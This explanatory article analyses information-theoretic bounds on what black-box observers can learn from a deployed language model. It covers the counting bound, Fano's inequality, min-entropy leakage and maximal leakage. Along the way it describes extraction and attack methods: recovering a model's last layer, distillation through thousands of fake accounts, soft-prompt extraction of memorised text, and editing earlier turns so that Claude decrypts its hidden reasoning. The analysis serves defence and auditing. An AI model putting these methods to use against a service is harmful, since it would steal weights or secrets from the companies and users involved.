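# Information-theoretic bounds on what output-only observers can learn from a deployed model

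## What is an output-only observer, and what is there to learn?

An output-only observer of an AI model sees the model's answers but not its weights (the billions of numbers set during training), its internal activations or the hardware it runs on. Almost everyone who uses a commercial chatbot is in this position, and so are the researchers, auditors, competitors and attackers who study such a model from outside, usually by choosing its inputs. Security researchers call this black-box access.

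Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, can be used to measure how much such an observer can learn. It treats the model as a channel that carries information to the observer, and it gives upper limits on how much any channel can carry. Those limits matter to companies that want to keep a model's weights or instructions secret. They matter as much to auditors, who need to know what they can learn by querying a model from outside.

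### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the computation behind each new token in one line:

f(p) = softmax(W · g(p))

Here p is the prompt, all the text so far. The function g is nearly the whole network, and it turns the prompt into a list of h numbers. The matrix W turns those numbers into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In Meta's original LLaMA models, h runs from 4,096 to 8,192 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens; GPT-4's has about 100,000. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent.

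The service then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prompt, and runs the computation again for the next one. Before the softmax, the service divides the scores by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the leading token in the example rises from 67 to 87 percent. At zero, the service always takes the top-scoring token, which engineers call greedy decoding. Many current models use the same process to write a long stretch of reasoning before the answer.

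Carlini and colleagues assume that the interface is a perfect oracle, so the observer learns only what follows from the query and the answer. This rules out side channels such as response times. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) lists several side-channel attacks, including Kocher's use of timing to break implementations of the RSA encryption system. Wei and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone whose program shares a server with a language model can recover the sizes of the model's hidden layers, and a bound for output-only observers does not apply to that person.

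### What a service returns, and what it accepts

Services differ in how much of the computation they show. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a guide for Google's developers, gives the example of a model that must label a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant as Positive, Negative or Neutral. A service that returns a hard label returns only the word "Neutral". One that returns log-probabilities adds the natural logarithm of each label's probability: −0.0214 for Neutral, −4.8219 for Positive and −5.6293 for Negative, or about 97.9, 0.8 and 0.4 percent. Google's interface can list up to 20 alternatives for each token.

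Most people get sampled text, a series of such draws without the scores. Some services add the model's visible reasoning. The most informative output would be the logits for the whole vocabulary at every step. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned this, and they studied the case as a first step toward more realistic ones.

The leading companies now show little of this. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for developers, still lists up to 20 log-probabilities per token, but OpenAI encrypts the reasoning tokens it returns. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must also omit log-probabilities and the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, and they can turn reasoning off on the smaller GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic returns at most a summary of its Claude models' reasoning, written by a different model, and Anthropic's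 *Thinking* lists more than a dozen models that omit even the summary unless the developer asks for it. LiteLLM, a tool that routes requests to many companies' models, warns that Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any temperature but the default. Someone studying a top model in late 2026 therefore mostly sees text sampled at a temperature they did not choose.

Services tend to restrict inputs less than outputs. GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 922,000 tokens of text and images and returns up to 128,000 tokens of text, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so a query can be about seven times as long as the longest answer. Some interfaces have also let users adjust the scores a model gives to tokens. At the time of Carlini and colleagues' work, OpenAI's customers could add a number between −100 and 100 to the scores of up to 300 chosen tokens.

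A model normally replaces each word with a vector before processing it. A soft prompt instead supplies freely chosen vectors, including ones that correspond to no word. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ETHICIST that uses soft prompts to extract memorised text from a model. OpenAI's documented inputs are text, images and files, so its customers cannot send soft prompts.

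Training examples are the other rich input. In fine-tuning, a customer submits examples of the behaviour they want, the company adjusts a private copy of the model to fit them, and the customer queries that copy. OpenAI is withdrawing this option. It notified developers on May 7, 2026 that availability would change, and existing active customers have until January 6, 2027 to start new training jobs, according to an email that a customer quotes in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

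### Four things an observer might want

People use "extraction" and "stealing" for several aims that call for very different amounts of information.

An output-only observer's most ambitious goal is to recover the model's weights. Zhao and colleagues judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, but Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models.

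An observer can make a functional copy of a model without the original weights by collecting many pairs of queries and answers and training a second model to reproduce them. How good the copy has to be depends on its purpose. Carlini and colleagues, following earlier work by Jagielski and colleagues, distinguish accuracy, where the copy performs as well as the original on a kind of task, from fidelity, where it gives the same output on every input. Accuracy is easier to achieve, since a copy can match the original's score while making different mistakes. It is usually enough for distillation, which trains one model on another's answers so that it acquires the other's abilities. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes industrial-scale distillation campaigns run through thousands of fake accounts.

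The observer may instead want one hidden fact, such as the system prompt (the instructions a developer places before every conversation), a passage the model has memorised, or a single yes-or-no property. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes a typical case in which the observer has the opening of a passage from the training data and wants its exact continuation. The observer has to get the model to generate candidates and then pick out the true one.

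Elicitation aims to make a behaviour appear, which is different from learning about the model. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, nevertheless treat it as a kind of learning. They define a target property T, such as a flag for whether a reply is harmful or a refusal, and ask how many bits the reply carries about T. This lets one formula cover both leaked system prompts and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safety training). But a limit on what an observer can learn does not by itself limit what they can elicit. An observer may find an input that works on the first try and learn almost nothing about the model. Another may be quite certain that the model can produce a certain text, having seen it do so for somebody else, and still not find an input that works for them.

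What an observer can learn also depends on who chooses the questions. In most of the literature, the observer chooses them, but some people only read transcripts that others obtained. Anthropic mentions shared and leaked transcripts, and distillers who carry harvested transcripts over to new accounts after a ban. Observers who do choose their questions may write the whole list in advance or adapt each question to the answers so far. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, the fixed lists required far more queries.

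### Bits, entropy and channels

One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose a service runs its model under one of eight hidden prompts, and an observer thinks all eight equally likely. Three yes-or-no questions that each halve the list will identify the prompt, so this secret amounts to 3 bits.

*Entropy* extends the count to unequal probabilities. For a secret S it is

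H(S) = Σ p(s) log₂(1/p(s)),

the average over all possible values s. Google's restaurant example shows how small it can be. With the three probabilities rescaled to sum to one, the entropy of the label is about 0.10 bits, against 1.58 if the labels were equally likely. Anyone who knows those odds learns very little from hearing that the label was Neutral.

The probabilities describe the observer's knowledge, since a deployed model's weights are fixed. The entropy of a system prompt is therefore lower for a former employee who remembers half of it than for a stranger. Storage size limits the entropy for every observer. Seven billion 16-bit weights hold at most 112 billion bits, and a 50-token passage from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens holds at most about 750 bits.

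*Conditional entropy*, written H(S|X), is the average uncertainty about S that remains after the observer sees X. Suppose the answer to a query reveals whether the hidden prompt is number five. The answer is yes one time in eight, and then no uncertainty remains. Otherwise seven candidates are left, which is 2.81 bits of uncertainty. The average is 2.46 bits.

*Mutual information* is the drop from the first figure to the second:

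I(S;X) = H(S) − H(S|X) = 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits.

*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) applies this formula with X as the transcript of all queries and answers so far, and takes the result as the total leakage of the secret.

A *channel* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible output for each possible input. Here the input is the secret and the output is the model's answer. The query determines which channel the secret passes through, and is not itself the input. If the secret is yes or no with equal probability, and the model answers wrongly 10 percent of the time, one answer reduces the observer's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the channel has carried 0.53 bits. A channel's *capacity* is the most it can carry per use, over all possible probabilities for the input.

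Mutual information is an average, so it can understate how easily an observer could guess a secret. Issa and colleagues repeat an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, applied here to a random 64-bit key. One system prints the whole key if it is divisible by eight and otherwise prints 1. A second system always prints the first nine bits. The mutual information is 8.2 bits for the first system and 9 for the second, so the second seems to leak slightly more. But an observer of the first system can guess the key with a probability of at least one in eight, compared with one in 2⁵⁵ for the second. Smith's own measure, min-entropy leakage, reflects this difference. It is the logarithm of the factor by which the output raises the chance of guessing the secret in one try, and it is about 61 bits for the first system and 9 for the second.

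### Do richer inputs matter?

A company that considers accepting images, soft prompts or training examples will hear two arguments about what this does to its secrets.

According to the first view, the size of the queries doesn't affect how much the observer can learn. The observer wrote the queries, so any new information about the secret must come from the answers. If the service replies only yes or no, a thousand replies convey at most a thousand bits, whether the queries were single words or vectors with a million entries. *The Query Channel* (2026), a study of methods that explain a model's prediction by masking parts of its input, contains a similar theorem: T uses of the channel convey at most T times its capacity, however the questioner adapts. On this view, the company should monitor how much information it sends out, and need not worry much about the queries it accepts.

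The second argument starts from the gap between how much information an answer could carry and how much it does carry. If there are eight possible prompts, asking whether the secret is number five yields 0.54 bits, while asking whether it is among the first four yields a full bit. Both replies are one word long, but the second carries nearly twice as much information. Richer inputs allow more questions, and some of the new ones may be much better than any of the old ones. Kaneko and Baldwin define the leakage of a query as the most information that any permitted input can yield, so it can rise but never fall as a service permits more inputs.

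Anthropic's experience offers some support for this. By editing the earlier turns of a conversation, users could get Claude to decrypt and print reasoning that the company meant to keep hidden. Anthropic responded by restricting inputs. On its newest models, the interface now returns an error if the messages, tools or instructions before a block of encrypted reasoning have changed, unless the developer agrees to have that block removed.

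A defender of the first argument can reply that the printed reasoning left the service as text, so it counted against the same ceiling as any other answer. How well that ceiling protects a secret depends on the secret's size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one answer of 128,000 tokens can carry up to about 2.1 million bits. A system prompt of a few thousand tokens would fit dozens of times over. The weights of a seven-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, could fill more than 50,000 such answers.

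## Does the limit on leakage depend on the form of the input?

The limit on what an output-only observer can learn does not depend on the form of the input. If each of n answers takes one of |Y| possible values, the answers carry at most n log₂|Y| bits about any secret, whether the observer sent words, images, soft prompts or training examples. How close an observer comes to this limit, called the counting bound, depends heavily on which inputs the service accepts.

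### How the queries drop out of the proof

S is the secret, Qᵢ is the i-th query, Yᵢ is the i-th answer, and Tᵢ is the transcript after i exchanges. T₀ contains only the random numbers, if any, that the observer will use to choose queries. The probabilities the observer assigns to the values of S already reflect what they knew beforehand.

The proof rests on the chain rule: the information in two messages equals the information in the first plus whatever the second adds for someone who has read the first. For a whole transcript this gives

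I(S;Tₙ) = Σᵢ [ I(S;Qᵢ | Tᵢ₋₁) + I(S;Yᵢ | Tᵢ₋₁, Qᵢ) ],

where i runs from 1 to n and the vertical bar marks what the observer already has.

Every query term is zero. The observer derives each query Qᵢ from the earlier exchanges Tᵢ₋₁ and their own random numbers, so anyone who already has Tᵢ₋₁ learns nothing more about the secret by reading Qᵢ. This holds however cleverly the observer adapts, because a query chosen from past answers adds nothing about the secret beyond what those answers supplied.

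That leaves the answers. Mutual information is symmetric, so each answer term equals the drop in uncertainty about the answer when someone learns the secret:

I(S;Yᵢ | Tᵢ₋₁, Qᵢ) = H(Yᵢ | Tᵢ₋₁, Qᵢ) − H(Yᵢ | S, Tᵢ₋₁, Qᵢ).

The subtracted part is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the secret, for instance because the model samples its words at random. It cannot be negative, so an answer contributes at most its own entropy. Entropy is highest when all |Y| values are equally likely, and then it is log₂|Y|. Adding up the n terms gives

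I(S;Tₙ) ≤ n log₂|Y|.

The limit on leakage does not depend on the size of a query. It also does not depend on whether the service remembers earlier queries, as a chatbot does within a conversation, because every step of the proof conditions on the whole transcript.

The final step, from the entropy of an answer to log₂|Y|, often makes the bound much looser. *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback*, a 2022 paper, discusses a puzzle about finding the counterfeits in a pile of coins, where each coin is counterfeit with probability one half. Weighing any group of coins reveals how many of them are counterfeit. With 1,000 coins, a weighing has at most 1,001 possible results, or about 10 bits, so the counting bound requires at least 101 weighings. But the result nearly always falls close to half the group, so its entropy is only about 6 bits. Anyone who plans all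 the weighings in advance therefore needs at least 166. The paper leaves open how much more information each weighing could yield if it were adapted to earlier results.

### What can break the bound

The query terms vanish only if the observer has no other access to the secret while writing the queries. If an employee who has read the system prompt suggests what to ask, the suggestions carry information that no answer supplied, and the limit rises by as many bits as they contain. Knowledge from before the first query does not raise the limit, since it only reduces how much the observer has left to learn.

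Answers must also have finite precision, because an exact real number has infinitely many digits, enough to hold any secret, and would make |Y| infinite. Deployed services send rounded numbers. A score in 32-bit format adds at most 32 bits to an answer.

"Answer" has to mean everything the observer receives, including how long the reply took, where it stops and whether it is an error message. Length and errors are easy to include by counting the end-of-reply marker as one more token and each error message as one more possible answer. Timing is easier to overlook, and it can add up to 10 bits per answer if the observer can tell apart 1,000 delays.

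A few extra bits per answer can greatly reduce the number of guesses an observer needs. In *Games for Security under Adaptive Adversaries*, Antonopoulos and Terauchi describe a login program that compares a guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so its running time reveals how many opening characters were right. For a password of 64 random bits, an observer who sees only "accepted" or "rejected" may need about 2⁶⁴ guesses. An observer who can also time the program needs at most 64, because each guess reveals at least one more bit of the password. Timing raises the limit on leakage per guess only from 1 bit to about 6.

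The choice of input also matters for timing. *On Aggregation of Information in Timing Attacks* (Rakotonirina and Köpf) compares two programs that run a slow function a varying number of times. The first runs it once for every position where a secret key and the user's message differ. If the key has two bits, an observer can determine it by timing the messages 00 and 01. The second runs the function once for every 1 in the key, whatever the message. An observer with an accurate clock and full knowledge of the program learns the number of 1s, but one who can only compare the times of different messages learns nothing, because the times are all the same.

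The same researchers find that timing makes a large secret easy to recover when the program consists of parts whose running times the observer can vary one at a time by choosing suitable messages. The number of measurements needed can then fall from exponential to linear in the number of parts. They use this to explain well-known attacks on RSA and on AES, another widely used encryption system. Designers who rely on the counting bound therefore have to either hide the timing or include it in the count.

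Finally, n must include the answers given to everyone who pools them. A limit of 1,000 answers per account becomes a limit of a million for someone with a thousand accounts, and the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported used thousands of accounts. A company also cannot find the total leakage by measuring what each account's answers reveal separately and adding up the results. Suppose a service gives one account a random bit, and gives another the secret bit, flipped if the random bit was 1. The two bits together reveal the secret, though neither reveals anything about it alone. The counting bound still holds, because it counts both bits.

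### Soft prompts and fine-tuning

The counting bound also applies to soft prompts, even though they contain much more data than text prompts. A soft prompt of 100 vectors for the smallest of the original LLaMA models consists of 409,600 numbers, or about 6.6 million bits at 16 bits each. If the service replies with one token from the model's vocabulary of 32,000, the reply carries at most 15 bits. The soft prompt itself, like any other query, adds no information about the model. An observer might try thousands of soft prompts to find a revealing one, but they learn only from the answers, and the bound counts every answer.

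The same limit applies when the observer can fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning produces a private copy that depends on both the company's secret weights and the observer's training examples. The copy stays on the company's servers, and the proof allows a service to change its internal state in any way between answers. One can treat the whole set of examples as part of a query. Fine-tuning might well increase how much each answer reveals, for example by making the copy recite memorised text that the original withholds, but the ceiling on each answer stays the same.

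This holds only if the observer receives nothing but answers. Many training systems also report how well the model fits the examples during training, and those figures count as answers. If a service returns gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in each input number, those count too. If a company lets customers download the adjusted weights, it has sent an answer as large as the model, and the bound no longer provides any protection.

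### How many tokens would the weights take?

To recover a secret exactly, an observer must reduce their uncertainty from H(S) to zero. The n answers can carry at most n log₂|Y| bits, so the observer needs n log₂|Y| ≥ H(S).

The weights of a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters hold up to 8 × 10¹² bits. If its vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, each output token carries at most log₂(200,000) = 17.6 bits. Conveying 8 × 10¹² bits would therefore take at least 4.5 × 10¹¹ tokens, or about 3.5 million answers of 128,000 tokens, the longest that GPT-6 Astra returns. At 100 tokens a second, a single stream would take 144 years. A thousand accounts working together could receive the same amount in under two months, so the rule about pooled answers matters in practice.

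These figures assume that the observer considers every setting of the weights equally likely. Training leaves patterns in the weights, so their entropy may be lower. If someone could compress the file to half its size without loss, the minimum number of tokens would halve too. But reaching 17.6 bits per token would require all 200,000 tokens to be equally likely at every step. Ordinary text never comes near that and would need many more tokens, though a server rigged to encode the weights in its output might come close.

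### The same ceiling, very different leakage

Small examples show that the upper limit may be a poor guide to what an observer actually learns. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or 13.3 bits of entropy if they are equally likely. If each query returns only yes or no, the counting bound implies that an observer needs at least 14 queries to be certain of finding the PIN.

An observer who may ask "is it above x?" can find the number with 14 questions. They start with x = 4999 and split the remaining range as evenly as possible each time, so almost every answer yields nearly a full bit.

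If the service answers only "is it x?", like an ordinary PIN check, it leaks very slowly. The first answer is no in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and yields about 0.0015 bits on average. A hundred different guesses together yield about 0.15 bits. Finding the PIN takes about 5,000 guesses on average and 9,999 at worst. Bultan (2021) points out in the lecture slides *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* that such a check leaks through its ordinary output even when it has no side channel.

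As with the eight hidden prompts earlier, the difference comes from how each question divides the possible secrets. "Is it above 4999?" splits them into two groups of 5,000, while "Is it 4999?" splits them into groups of 1 and 9,999.

Antonopoulos and Terauchi make the same point with a program that takes a position from the user and returns the bit of the secret at that position. A correct login check, which reveals only whether a guess equals the secret, also has two possible outputs, so an analyst who counted outputs would rate the two programs equally safe. For a 64-bit secret, however, a user can learn the whole secret from the first program in 64 queries, but may need about 2⁶⁴ with the login check.

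Antonopoulos and Terauchi distinguish such programs using a game between an Attacker, who chooses the queries, and a Defender, who chooses the answers. The Defender can keep changing the secret, as long as it fits every answer she has given. Against a login check, she keeps answering "no", and each answer rules out one candidate. When the program reveals a bit that the Attacker chooses, either answer rules out half of the remaining candidates. Antonopoulos and Terauchi prove that a program is secure for a given number of queries and a given chance of success exactly when the Defender can win the corresponding game.

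### What adapting to the answers gains

The login and PIN examples come from the study of quantitative information flow, in which computer scientists measure how much a program's visible behaviour reveals about its secret data. Much of the early work concerned passive eavesdroppers. Analysing an observer who chooses each query based on earlier answers requires a different model.

In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks* (2007), Köpf and Basin treat a query as dividing the possible secrets into groups, and its answer as identifying the group that contains the true secret. A strategy is a tree, with a query at each branching point and a branch for each answer. Their small example has four keys, numbered 1 to 4, and three permitted queries, which amount to asking whether the key is above 1, above 2 or above 3. An adaptive observer can find the key in two queries,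 by first asking whether it is above 2 and then choosing the query that separates the remaining pair, while an observer who has to fix the list in advance needs all three.

Köpf and Basin then ask how much uncertainty remains after n steps of the best possible strategy. In their simulations of one kind of arithmetic circuit, a single timing measurement did not fully determine the key, but a second could reveal the rest. Köpf and Basin (2011) also applied the approach to a security protocol, so it is not limited to hardware.

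Their exhaustive search for the best strategy takes a number of steps that grows as |M| raised to the power rⁿ, where |M| is the number of permitted queries, r is the largest number of groups a query can create, and n is the number of rounds. With ten yes-or-no questions and five rounds, that factor is 10³². They therefore also use a greedy method, which always picks the query that leaves the least uncertainty on average after the next answer. It is much faster but may miss a query whose benefit comes only later.

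In *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, Boreale and Pampaloni extend the model to answers that contain randomness. They prove the chain rule for a wide class of uncertainty measures besides Shannon's entropy, so the leakage of a strategy equals the leakage of its first query plus the average leakage of the later queries, calculated from the observer's updated beliefs. This lets them find the best strategy by working backwards from the last query, which reduces the corresponding factor from 10³² to 64 million for ten yes-or-no questions and five rounds.

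They also bound how much an observer can gain by adapting, at least when the service answers each query independently of the others. If an adaptive strategy lasts l rounds and draws on h different queries, a fixed list that contains each of those queries l times leaks at least as much. The order of the queries doesn't affect what the observer finally believes, so this list covers every path the adaptive observer might have taken. If the answers involve no randomness, repeating a query reveals nothing new, so asking each of the h queries once is enough.

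That guarantee is reassuring for a database that permits only a few questions, but h can be very large. Boreale and Pampaloni illustrate this with N numbered envelopes. One holds a secret bit, and each of the others holds a note giving that envelope's number. Someone who can read a note before choosing the next envelope opens at most two, while someone who must choose all the envelopes in advance may have to open nearly all of them.

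The PIN shows the same gap. With "is it above x?", an adaptive observer needs 14 queries, but a fixed list needs all 9,999 useful values of x, because only one question can separate each pair of neighbouring PINs. For example, only "is it above 4999?" separates 4999 from 5000. The advantage disappears if the service also accepts questions about the PIN's binary digits, because the observer can ask for all 14 in advance. So adapting helps when the permitted questions are limited, but a richer set of questions can make it unnecessary. For a language model, which accepts a practically unlimited number of different prompts, the theorem offers little protection against an adaptive observer. Kaneko and Baldwin's finding that fixed lists needed far more queries is consistent with this analysis.

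### How leakage grows, and where it stops

Some services change as they are used, so the same query may reveal more or less later. In *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, Mestel (2019) considers two users, Alice and Bob, who both send inputs to such a system, and asks how much Bob can learn about what Alice does. He measures min-entropy leakage, maximised over all probability distributions on Alice's behaviour. If the system is deterministic, this is the logarithm of the number of different output sequences Bob could see under his best strategy. There are at most |Y|ⁿ such sequences, so the counting bound limits this leakage too.

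Mestel's main result is that, in a deterministic system with a finite number of internal states, the maximum leakage grows either linearly or logarithmically with the length of the interaction. In his example of linear growth, a relay passes Alice's messages to Bob and can leak 1,000 bits in 1,000 steps. In his example of logarithmic growth, a scheduler lets Alice take a shared resource from Bob once and later give it back, so Bob can learn only when she did each. There are about n²/2 ways to choose those two moments in n steps, so 1,000 steps leak about 19 bits, and doubling the number of steps adds only two more.

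Mestel regards logarithmic growth as broadly safe, because it gives Bob at most a polynomial speed-up over trying every possibility, whereas linear growth can give him an exponential one. He also gives an efficient algorithm for deciding which kind of growth a system has. He leaves open the problem of systems with random behaviour, which include models that sample their answers.

If the secret is fixed, like a system prompt or a set of weights, leakage cannot grow forever. Two secrets are indistinguishable if every permitted query produces the same answers, with the same probabilities, under both. No strategy can tell such a pair apart, but an observer with unlimited queries can tell apart any other pair. Boreale and Pampaloni show that if there are K groups of mutually indistinguishable secrets, total leakage is at most log₂K bits, whether queries are chosen adaptively or fixed in advance.

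In one example, an observer wants to know which row of a ten-patient hospital table belongs to a certain man, and may ask for his postcode, age and discharge date. Two pairs of rows agree on all three, so the ten rows form eight groups. Asking for all three yields an average of 2.92 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify his row, and further questions about them add nothing. The same kind of limit applies to neural networks. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the stored weights but leaves the outputs the same, apart from rounding, so someone who sees only outputs cannot tell which arrangement the company has stored.

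The form of the input can change the actual leakage, even though it doesn't change the counting bound. Suppose an observer wants to tell apart two equally likely models that answer every text identically but respond differently to a certain image. If the service accepts only text, a million answers reveal nothing, but if it accepts images, one yes-or-no answer can be enough to identify the model, which is one bit of leakage.

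The observer still has to find the right image. Boreale and Pampaloni show how hard this kind of search can be with a system that holds a single secret bit. The system returns the bit if the query satisfies a certain logical formula and returns 0 otherwise, so only a query that satisfies the formula reveals anything about the bit. Deciding whether such a query exists is NP-hard, which means no known method solves it efficiently in every case, even for someone who knows the formula.

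## How many answers does an observer need to be confident?

The counting bound limits how many bits an observer receives, but companies and auditors usually want to know how likely the observer is to name the right secret. If the secret has many equally likely values, the observer can be confident only after receiving nearly all the bits that identify it. If only two candidates remain, the number of answers needed depends on how much the model's answers would differ between them, and one answer can be enough. In October 2025, Kaneko and Baldwin proposed a single formula for both situations. The formula is false for two candidates and very weak for long secrets, but other researchers have already adopted it.

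### Fano's inequality

The standard link between bits and errors is Fano's inequality. Suppose the secret S has K equally likely values. The observer reads the transcript Tₙ, names one value, and is wrong with probability P. A helper who knows the secret could remove the observer's remaining uncertainty with a short message. In it, the helper says whether the guess was right and, if it was wrong, which of the other K − 1 values is correct. The first part takes about h(P) bits on average, where

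h(P) = P log₂(1/P) + (1 − P) log₂(1/(1 − P))

is the entropy of an event with probability P. The correction takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits, and the helper needs it only a fraction P of the time. The remaining uncertainty cannot exceed the average length of a message that removes it, so

H(S|Tₙ) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(K − 1).

The left side equals log₂K minus the leakage I(S;Tₙ), and h(P) is never more than 1. Rearranging gives a simpler and slightly weaker form:

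P ≥ 1 − (I(S;Tₙ) + 1) / log₂K.

By the chain rule from the previous section, n answers leak at most nC bits if no answer can add more than C bits, whatever the observer has learned before. An observer who wants an error of at most ε therefore needs

n ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂K − 1) / C.

C is at most log₂|Y|. For a 50-token passage from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, log₂K is about 748 bits, and each token of output carries at most 15 bits. An observer who starts with no idea of what the passage contains needs at least 45 tokens of output to be 90 percent sure of it, and at least 50 to be 99 percent or even 99.99 percent sure. For a long secret, nearly all the output needed is due to the secret's size, and the last few points of confidence add very little.

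### Why an average can mislead

Fano's inequality gives a much weaker bound when an observer has only a small chance of success. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) gives the example of a program that prints the last 5 bits of a random 32-bit number. The other 27 bits remain unknown, so the observer's best guess has a 1 in 134 million chance of being right. Fano's inequality guarantees only that the observer will be wrong at least 81 percent of the time.

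A better inequality could not close this gap, because the same average can describe very different risks. Smith's two systems from the first section show this. The all-or-nothing system prints a whole 64-bit key one time in eight, and the nine-bit system always prints nine bits of it. Fano's inequality gives a minimum error of about 86 percent for the all-or-nothing system, whose mutual information is 8.2 bits, and 84 percent for the nine-bit system, whose mutual information is 9 bits. The first figure is close to the true error of 87.5 percent. The second is far too low, because an observer of the nine-bit system is almost certain to guess wrong. Any general lower bound on error computed from mutual information must also hold for systems like the all-or-nothing one, so it will be far too low for the nine-bit system.

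The average number of guesses can mislead in the same way. An observer of the all-or-nothing system who keeps guessing until they find the key needs about 7 × 10¹⁸ guesses on average, but one time in eight they need only one guess.

Smith therefore measures the threat directly. He defines the *vulnerability* of a secret as the probability of its most likely value, which is the chance that an observer guesses it in one try. After the answers arrive, the observer names whichever value is then most likely, and the new vulnerability is the average chance that this guess is right:

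V(S|Tₙ) = Σ max p(s) p(y|s),

where the sum runs over all possible answer sequences y, and the maximum is over secrets s. Min-entropy leakage is log₂ of the ratio V(S|Tₙ)/V(S).

This measure has its own counting bound. No probability p(y|s) exceeds 1, so each term in the sum is at most V(S). An observer who chooses queries by a fixed rule can see at most |Y|ⁿ different answer sequences, because each query follows from the answers before it. Therefore

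V(S|Tₙ) ≤ |Y|ⁿ V(S).

If the observer also uses random numbers to choose queries, the same limit holds for every value of those numbers, and so on average.

Seeing n real answers can improve an observer's chance of success by at most a factor of |Y|ⁿ. An observer with no access to the service could invent all n answers at random and then guess as if they were real. The invented answers would match the ones the service would have sent with probability 1/|Y|ⁿ, so this observer's chance of success is at least 1/|Y|ⁿ times that of an observer with real answers. It also cannot exceed V(S), the best chance possible without the service.

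For small chances of success, the min-entropy leakage bound is much stronger than Fano's inequality. Suppose an observer gets only yes-or-no answers and wants a 50 percent chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN. The observer needs 13 answers, but Fano's inequality requires only 6, which can raise the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 10,000 to at most 64 in 10,000. Fano's inequality gives the lower number because it uses only the total of 6 bits, and a system that printed the whole PIN 45 percent of the time would also leak 6 bits on average. Min-entropy leakage takes into account that six yes-or-no answers can never contain a whole PIN.

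When answers are noisy, a bound based on mutual information can require more answers than one based on the chance of a correct guess. For example, a service might report any chosen bit of a 64-bit key, but correctly only 60 percent of the time. Each answer carries at most 0.029 bits of mutual information, so Fano's inequality requires at least 2,147 answers for 99 percent confidence. Each answer can also multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most 1.2, which suggests that 244 answers might be enough. Both figures are lower bounds, so anyone who sets a limit on queries can calculate both and use the larger.

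Min-entropy leakage also shows how a service that leaks very few bits can help an observer for whom a small chance of success is enough. A hundred different guesses at the PIN leak only 0.15 bits of mutual information, but they raise the observer's chance of naming it from 0.01 to 1.01 percent, since the observer may find it during the hundred guesses and otherwise gets one more try. The chance rises by a factor of 101, or 6.7 bits of min-entropy leakage.

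Still, no single number can describe every threat. Smith compares the all-or-nothing system with one that always prints the key except for its last three bits. Both have a min-entropy leakage of about 61 bits. An observer allowed eight guesses is certain to get the key from the second system but usually fails with the first. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, however, the all-or-nothing system may be more dangerous, because its output shows observers whether they know the key, so they can wait to guess until they do.

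### What if the observer wants only part of the secret?

Min-entropy leakage is defined for an observer who wants the whole secret and has exactly one guess. Someone studying a chatbot may care only about a single sentence of its system prompt, or whether the prompt mentions a competitor.

Issa and colleagues remove the first assumption with a measure called *maximal leakage*. They consider everything an observer might want to guess that depends on the secret, including quantities that depend on it only by chance, and take the one for which the answers help most. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which the answers raise the chance of guessing that quantity. It seems to require a search through infinitely many possible aims, but Issa and colleagues prove that it equals

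log₂ Σ max p(y|s),

where the sum runs over the possible answers y and the maximum is over all secrets s that the observer considers possible. The formula does not contain the probabilities of the secrets. A company can therefore calculate it without knowing what the observer wants or how likely they think each secret is.

Again no term exceeds 1, so the maximal leakage of n answers is at most n log₂|Y|. The counting bound therefore applies to every part and property of the secret as well as the whole. Issa and colleagues also show that maximal leakage stays the same if the observer gets several guesses, wants only an approximate value, or decides what to guess after seeing the answers.

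Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information, and it can be larger by any factor. If one answer reports a fair coin flip correctly 60 percent of the time, the mutual information is 0.029 bits and the maximal leakage is 0.26 bits. As the accuracy falls toward 50 percent, both approach zero, but their ratio grows without limit. A company that has measured a small mutual information therefore cannot multiply it by a fixed safety factor to get a limit on guessing.

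A related result, the "Miracle" theorem, covers rewards as well as guesses. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) describes an observer's aim with a gain function, which assigns each possible guess a value between 0 and 1, depending on the true secret. A nearly correct guess might earn 0.9, and a list of ten candidates might earn 1 if it contains the secret. The theorem states that the answers multiply the observer's expected gain by at most the largest factor by which they could multiply the chance of guessing the secret in one try. This holds for every gain function and any prior knowledge. If each of n answers has |Y| possible values, the answers can multiply the expected gain by at most |Y|ⁿ.

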